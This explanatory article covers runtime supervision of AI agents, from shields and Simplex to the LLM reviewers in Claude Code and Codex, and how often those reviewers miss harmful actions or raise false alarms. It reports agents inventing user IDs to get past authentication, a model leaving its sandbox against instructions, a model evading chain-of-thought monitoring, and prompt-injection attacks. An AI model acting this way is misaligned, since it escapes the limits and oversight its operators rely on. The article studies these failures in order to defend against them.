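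The post-posed version also works with an agent that has already finished training, but an agent trained with it may never learn to be safe by itself. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, that reward doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. Even if it receives a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, its final policy may still include them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

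### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex* architecture, the supervisor takes over for longer than a single action. *S3A* (2012) describes the architecture's principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) calls its three parts the *advanced controller*, the *baseline controller* and the *decision module*. The advanced controller performs well but may have bugs. Engineers certify the decision module and the simpler baseline controller in advance.

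At each step, the advanced controller proposes an action and the decision module checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the baseline controller takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe *recoverable*. Designers commonly decide when to switch by leaving a margin around these states, large enough to cover the furthest the system could move before the next check.

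The system also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* designs, which return control as soon as the system is safe again, from *latched* designs, which keep control until a specified condition is met. If a pilot is unconscious, for example, a designer might want the backup to keep flying until the pilot responds.

This division of labour makes certification easier. Commercial aviation may require that a failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, and they would have to start again after every software change. With Simplex, they can replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the other two parts.

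When even the backup is too complex to verify in advance, the supervisor can simulate what it would do from the next state and check that it reaches a state known to be safe, such as a stopped car, a circling plane or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers prevented collisions between groups of F-16s despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

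These guarantees depend on the agent being unable to interfere with the supervisor. *S3A* runs the decision module and the backup on a separate chip so that malware in the complex controller cannot easily disable them. Separating the supervisor from the agent also makes sense when a software agent can edit files, because the supervisor's rules may be in one of them.

### The shared guarantee

The guarantees behind shields and Simplex have the same short proof. Let *R* be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Suppose that:

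1. No state in *R* breaks a safety rule.
2. If the system is in *R* and the backup acts, the next state is also in *R*.
3. The supervisor lets the agent act only if every possible next state is in *R*. Otherwise, the backup acts.

If the system starts in *R*, it stays there forever. The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in *R* at some step. The next state is also in *R*, by the third condition if the agent acts and by the second if the backup acts. Since the system never leaves *R*, it never breaks a safety rule, by the first condition.

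For a shield, *R* is the winning region, and for Simplex it is the set of recoverable states. Supervisory control theory uses the same reasoning, but its backup is to disable events. The second condition then requires that no uncontrollable event can take the system out of *R*.

The proof holds for any agent, whether it is well trained, untrained or trying to crash the car. It does not cover whether the agent finishes its task, so *R* can include states that are not live in Zilberstein's original sense, such as the state of a car that stays parked forever.

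A car approaching a wall illustrates the third condition. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The supervisor checks the distance every half second, during which the car covers 10 metres. The backup must therefore take over if the car is less than 50 metres from the wall at any check.

Suppose the supervisor checks when the car is 62 metres from the wall. Half a second later, at the next check, the car will be at 52 metres, so the agent can continue. At 52 metres it can continue again, because the car will still have 42 metres at the next check. At 42 metres, the next check would come at 32, which is too late to start braking. The backup therefore takes over and brakes, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. If the backup had waited for one more check, the car would have hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

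The calculation assumes that the agent keeps a constant speed. If the agent could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car might cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the backup would have to take over at least 54.35 metres from the wall. More frequent checks give the agent more freedom. With a check every tenth of a second, an agent keeping a constant speed could stay in control until the car was 42 metres from the wall. If a human needed five seconds to take over, the handover would have to begin 140 metres from the wall.

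### Learning the supervisor from a human

All three designs need somebody to define the danger in advance. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to avoid this by training a program to imitate a human supervisor. They tested the idea on three Atari games in three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each attempt.
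2. They trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the human would block. They set it to block anything even slightly suspicious, accepting false alarms in order to avoid misses.
3. The Blocker replaced the human, and the agent played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

An agent's death does no harm in an Atari game, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 of these in each game.

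| Game | Catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision |

The results were especially good in Pong, where the same Blocker worked with several other agents, including one trained to seek out catastrophes. Penalties without blocking did not work as well. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes rose as high as 0.3. Saunders and colleagues think the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were after avoiding them for a while, and had to cause another to relearn it.

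Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without supervision.

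The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still 100 deaths per million frames. A supervisor that met the conditions of the induction proof would also have blocked the new strategy, because the proof covers every possible action. The Blocker was reliable only in situations that resembled its training data, and the agent had an incentive to find situations outside it.

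The method also requires a lot of human time when catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per frame, a catastrophe occurred every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, which works out to about 4.4 hours of human time. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken about 110 days, so a safer agent makes it harder to train a supervisor.

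Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge. They estimated that supervising it would take a human at least a year; at 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. They suggest, among other remedies, calling the human only when the agent approaches somewhere new or dangerous, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a danger.

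Later systems have automated more of the supervisor's job. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes work by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) presents a separate intervention agent for robots, which learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. A human remains available as a last resort. In most of the earlier systems it reviews, the operator had to decide when to step in and what to do. Automating these decisions saves human effort, but a learned supervisor can still miss a situation that its training did not cover.

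### What the guarantees require

The induction proof guarantees safety only if the model is correct, the supervisor can detect the danger, and the backup can deal with it. In the example of the car and the wall, the model assumes a dry road on which the car can brake at 5 m/s², so the supervisor brakes 42 metres from the wall. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop and would hit the wall at 8 m/s.

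Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that include a range of possible behaviour. A designer could always assume wet-road braking and have the backup take over by 60 metres. The car would then be safe on wet and dry roads, but the backup would intervene earlier than necessary on dry ones. If the designer also allowed for ice, the car might become too slow to be useful.

Danger from a wall is easy to detect because a sensor can measure the distance, but it is much harder to detect that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. A shield is similarly limited because it can enforce rules only about things in its model. The water tank's shield, for example, does not account for whether the water is clean.

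The need for a capable backup also rules out some tasks. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues included only catastrophes that the human could prevent at the last moment. They excluded cases such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor can handle such cases only if it can predict the consequences of an action that far ahead.

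Open-ended software tasks rarely meet all three requirements. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort out a dispute with a supplier. A complete model would have to predict how the supplier will react to an email. The danger might be that the email concedes something the company did not intend to, which no simple measurement can detect. Once the agent has sent the email, no backup can undo it. Parts of the task may still be suitable. For example, a program can easily enforce a rule that the agent may not pay more than $1,000 without approval.

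### Runtime enforcement for language-model agents

Most recent work on guarantees for language-model agents concentrates on supervisors that check an agent's tool calls. The agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or makes a payment, and the supervisor checks each call before it takes effect. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists two examples: AgentSpec, in which developers write rules for an agent's behaviour, and ShieldAgent, which checks actions against explicit safety policies.

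Some rules depend on the order of events, such as a rule that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such rules into logic and restricts the text the model can generate so that it cannot produce a call that breaks them. The method resembles a preemptive shield. The paper reports that agents followed the rules in 100% of cases on several benchmarks and caused no harm, while completing at least as many tasks as with other safeguards.

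A perfect score means that the agent followed the written rules, but those rules may leave out something important. *Soteria* (2026) gives an example contract for a payment tool that requires a positive amount and a valid payment method before the call, and a confirmation number afterwards. A $500 payment to the wrong supplier would meet all these conditions. Both Agent-C and Soteria can generate formal rules from a written policy, and a mistake in that translation would carry over into what the supervisor enforces. Soteria includes a validation step for this reason.

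Blocking a harmful call leaves the task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily make the overall result safe. In tests on the τ-Bench benchmark, agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and looked for other unsafe routes after the supervisor blocked the direct one. The agent in Road Runner did much the same. A supervisor that checks one call at a time may approve every step of a harmful plan. The survey found that runtime monitors are the most practical approach so far but give guarantees for only one step or a few. Methods that check longer sequences face the same explosion in the number of states as supervisory control theory.

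A veto can still help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark in which simple checks before each call improved both safety and task success. Without the checks, the agent sometimes made a forbidden change that went unnoticed and that it could not repair. When the supervisor blocked the change, the agent could try something else.

Soteria prepares a verified plan in advance to make recovery more reliable. When its monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan instead of improvising. This is closer to Simplex than a plain veto is, but the language model still has to carry out the plan, while the baseline controller in a Simplex system acts by itself.

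The supervisor also needs the right information. Suppose an agent may not send text from a confidential file to anyone outside the company. To enforce this rule, the supervisor needs a record of where each passage in an email came from. A log of tool calls may show only that the agent read some files and later sent a message, and a more powerful rule language would not supply the missing information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent behaviour from existing security benchmarks to test whether formal rules could detect harmful sequences. It found that the method's value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rules could express.

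*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines two senses in which these supervisors can be "certified". In the first, the supervisor enforces a rule correctly, provided that the tests it relies on give the right answers. In the second, it keeps the average risk below a limit under stated assumptions about probability. Neither means that the agent is safe in general. Suppose a rule forbids confidential emails and a classifier decides which emails are confidential. If the classifier misses 2% of them, the supervisor can enforce the rule perfectly and still let through one confidential email in 50. The proof covers the rule's enforcement but not the classifier's judgement of what an email means. Developers often use a second language model for such judgements, and it comes with no such proof.

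## Language models as supervisors of software agents

A language model can make judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a request to tidy up files also covers deleting them, but developers have to measure how often the model is wrong. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now let a model approve actions that a person used to approve. The feature is called *auto mode* in Claude Code and *Auto-review* in Codex. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans.

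### One action under review

Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal log of incidents. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In auto mode, such a command goes through five steps:

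1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can check in the version history. The delete command is neither, so it goes to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer, a language model, receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and a policy. The policy lists more than 20 kinds of action to block and a few exceptions, and users can edit it.
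3. The reviewer gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point.
4. If the answer is "block", the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons step by step. The user's request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo, so the block should stand.
5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the block. It could, for example, show the user the list and ask which branches to delete.

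This is a veto, so the agent stays in control unless repeated refusals return the session to manual approval. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, repeated refusals end the session.

Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the reviewer receives, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (*prompt injection*). A separate program scans that material before the agent reads it. The reviewer did worse on unauthorised actions when Anthropic left the explanations and contents in. But without them, if the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

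OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, also receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, and can run read-only checks of its own, according to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*. It could therefore look for the job number in the results, but it could also read a misleading excuse from the agent. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

Codex also sends fewer actions to its reviewer. The agent works in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks for approval only to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to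 continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody.

### Measured errors

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 generated attempts to send confidential data outside the company:

| Measure | One-word answer alone | With step-by-step reasoning |
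|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on unauthorised actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 19 out of 20 false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the one-word answer would have blocked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

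The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss too.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out, but only 90.2% when the test included deletions and tampering. Many of those extra misses were cases that OpenAI's researchers also considered minor. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. The other 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because people sometimes approve requests they should refuse.

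An outside test of auto mode produced far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode blocked only 27 of the 142 actions that went too far, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published figures imply that the fixed rules let through 51 of the 115 misses without sending them to the reviewer. Of the actions that went too far and did reach the reviewer, it still missed 70%. The account is second-hand and the test was built around difficult cases, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use. But a company with many vague requests and shared systems should not assume that its miss rate will be close to 17%.

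An automated reviewer that misses many dangerous commands may still do better than the person it replaces. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks were asked at one point to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers protecting their own projects would probably do better than these testers, who worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them.

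Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Escalation and rare harm

A reviewer can also pass the actions it flags to a person for a decision. This is called *escalation*, and its value depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

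As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A language model reviewing the actions catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, and misses one harmful action. A person who spends two minutes on each of the 109 flagged actions needs about 3.6 hours. Looking at all 10,000 actions for 10 seconds each would take about 28 hours.

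The person still sees 11 false alarms for every harmful action, even though the reviewer correctly clears 99% of harmless ones. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the flagged actions would be. The person could then fall back into the habit of approving everything. In the original example, a person who wrongly approved two of the nine harmful actions would raise the number that got through from one to three.

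Anthropic's measured rates can replace the invented ones, using the misses on unauthorised actions:

| Reviewer | Actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 109 | 1 | 3.6 hours |
| One-word answer alone | 858 | 0.7 | 28.6 hours |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 48 | 1.7 | 1.6 hours |

With the one-word answer alone, the person's review would take about as long as looking at every action for 10 seconds. That is 27 hours more than the full process, and it would catch about one more harmful action. This would be worth the extra time if the action might destroy a customer database, but not if it would delete a test file.

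When either product flags an action, the agent normally tries another approach before a person gets involved, so most false alarms cause a retry instead of an interruption. In OpenAI's illustration, only three of the 10,000 actions reached the user, who would spend six minutes on them at two minutes each.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and an agent makes three different harmful attempts, at least one will pass 27% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Without a limit, an agent that kept trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. Claude Code and Codex both stop after three refusals in a row, and Codex also stops after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews.

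### Shared blind spots

A company could add a second reviewer and block an action if either one objects. As with two human supervisors, this helps less if both tend to miss the same actions. When both have the same miss rate *m*, the share they both miss is

*m*² + *r m*(1 − *m*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 10%, two reviewers miss 1% together if their misses are independent (*r* = 0), 5.5% if *r* = 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same actions (*r* = 1).

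The second reviewer also adds false alarms. In the escalation example, two reviewers with independent errors would flag about 209 actions instead of 109. The person would spend 7 hours on review instead of 3.6 and catch, on average, 0.9 more harmful actions. If the reviewers missed the same actions but raised different false alarms, the person would spend extra hours without catching any more harmful actions.

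Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for these similarities, so two highly accurate models from different companies may not be independent reviewers.

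Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. A reviewer could approve an agent's mistake for the same reason, and the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex usually check agents from their own company.

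These percentages cannot directly replace *r* in the formula. A reviewer facing a harmful action can be wrong only by approving it, so the relevant figure is how often both reviewers are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a closer measure. Among cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. For four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2% to 47%. If two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful actions overlapped as much as the pair with the 47% share, both would miss the same 6.3% or so of harmful actions. The wide range suggests that a company should measure the overlap between its own reviewers instead of assuming a typical value.

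Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. A company could instead block an action whenever any of 15 reviewers objected, but if each reviewer independently objected to 1% of harmless actions, this would block 14% of them.

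People and models may also miss the same dangerous commands. Totals from Anthropic's study of paid testers imply that people caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both. A sandbox that blocks all network access does so however harmless a command looks, so it can stop some actions that both a person and a model would approve.

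### Auditing the reviewer

An auditor can check a reviewer by looking for harmful actions in a random sample of those it approved. If a share *p* of approved actions is harmful, a sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, when the sample contains no harmful actions. If an auditor finds none in a sample of 1,000, the harmful share is therefore probably below 0.3%.

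In the escalation example, only 0.1% of actions were harmful before review, so a reviewer that approved everything would still pass an audit of 1,000 actions about 37% of the time. An auditor would need about 3,000 clean samples to show that fewer than 0.1% of approved actions were harmful, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than 0.01% were, which is roughly the rate for the reviewer in the example. At two minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 1,000 hours.

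The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful action. If it misses half of them, the limit for a clean sample of 1,000 doubles to 0.6%. A language model auditor may miss the same harmful actions as the reviewer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tested Claude models on reviewing faulty code, also used Claude models to help grade the reviews, and lists this as a limitation. The study also checked whether the largest model would change its verdict when reviewing the same code again, but 20 repeats could show only that this happened less than about 16% of the time.

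An auditor can estimate the miss rate more efficiently by planting known harmful actions, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for human supervisors. If a reviewer catches all of 300 planted actions, its miss rate on actions of that kind is probably below 1%. This covers only the kinds of harm the auditor thought of, so random samples of real work are still useful for finding others.

Repeating the same test can make a sample look larger than it is. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, so the upper limit for a new scenario is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

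The zero is also weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off. The comparison is clearer for Codex, where the same attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the sandbox may account for part of that difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may be different.

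An audit can go out of date whenever the developer changes the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases and gave Anthropic a list of successful attacks. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Retesting only the old failures would not have revealed these new misses. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

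### Monitoring a whole task

A reviewer can judge every action correctly and still miss a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in an internal model designed to work by itself for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the model went outside its sandbox to submit them publicly, as the benchmark's instructions asked. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps led to a result that nobody would have approved.

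OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, since its models had been more likely to lose track of them as a task went on. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is exceeding a limit. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session as a safe stop and request a handover by alerting the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

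OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious failures in the next several weeks.

The evidence for the monitor is promising but limited. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, and the tasks came from failures that OpenAI already knew about. One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, but an assessment based on what it could have done might have been less favourable.

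A monitor for whole tasks also has to read much more than a reviewer of single actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the monitor reads the full record after each one, it reads about 500,000 entries in total. Checking every 50 actions would reduce this to 10,500, but a harmful sequence could continue for up to 49 more actions before the next check. A designer could combine a reviewer for actions that are hard to undo with periodic checks of the whole record.

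### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Some monitors also read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working through a problem. This can reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

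The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy and extend Astra's new design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

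OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. If the monitoring relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of this drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI has added monitoring whenever outside users run Astra with tools, and says that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

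The reviewers in auto mode and Auto-review never receive the model's private reasoning, so a less readable chain of thought does not directly affect them. They can block a harmful command even if the model hides its purpose. But they are less useful when a command looks harmless and only the reasoning reveals its purpose. If the chain of thought were lost, only monitors that can infer a plan from actions alone would be able to catch such cases.

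### What people still decide

When review is automatic, people approve fewer individual actions, but they still have to set the agent's permissions, decide difficult cases, audit the reviewer and answer for the results.

Permissions determine what reaches the reviewer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs without network access by default and, on a user's own computer, can usually change files only in the current project. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's policy for its own staff, which allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Adding one scratch folder is a much smaller change than allowing every Python program. Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that broad because they would let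 commands skip the reviewer.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a single specification for a whole application. The specification would list the agents, tools and data, the actions that need a person's permission, and how far the agents may change this setup while the application is running. An auditor could then compare what happened with what the organisation had allowed.

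When an action reaches a person, their decision may not be final. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that the reviewer has refused. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy forbids the action. In Claude Code, a user who wants to send confidential data outside has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The people who write the policy are responsible for these limits, which a model enforces.

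Users also need a way to step in without waiting for an alert. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work. Either can leave an action half finished, so the system needs a rule for whether to abort, complete or undo it.

The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities warned that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. They called for research on ways to check this kind of oversight. In their guidance on agents, human oversight is a separate principle from automatic checks during operation and from the ability to interrupt an agent.

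### Accountability and the law

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when each step is supervised less, accountability for the result must be clearer. If nobody approves each step, an organisation needs other ways to show who authorised an action, stop it in time, check the result and repair any damage. If a software travel agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, a complete log would help its developers, but the passenger first needs to find out what happened, who is responsible and how to get the ticket back.

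Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see which parts of this process they described clearly:

| Part of the process | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of its actions | 37 |
| When someone or something can stop it | 6 |
| Whether the checker is independent | 4 |
| How to recover from a mistake | 2 |
| How to challenge a decision | 1 |

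The sample was not representative, and companies may have safeguards that they do not publish. Still, Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose technically detailed documents, so brevity alone probably does not explain the gaps. Without information on independence or recovery, an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer tends to overlook the same errors as the agent, or what happens after it misses something.

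Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A language model could help them do this but could not replace them, because the article requires oversight by natural persons.

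The requirement does not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use rather than by how independently they act. An agent that decides who gets into a university could be high-risk, while a general coding agent usually would not be, even if it could delete a company's database.

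Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems meant to work mostly without people. A university could assign an employee to oversee an admissions agent, but if the agent made thousands of decisions a day, the employee could examine only a few of them. The university would still have to decide which cases the agent must escalate, how many others to audit, and who can reverse a decision after an applicant complains.
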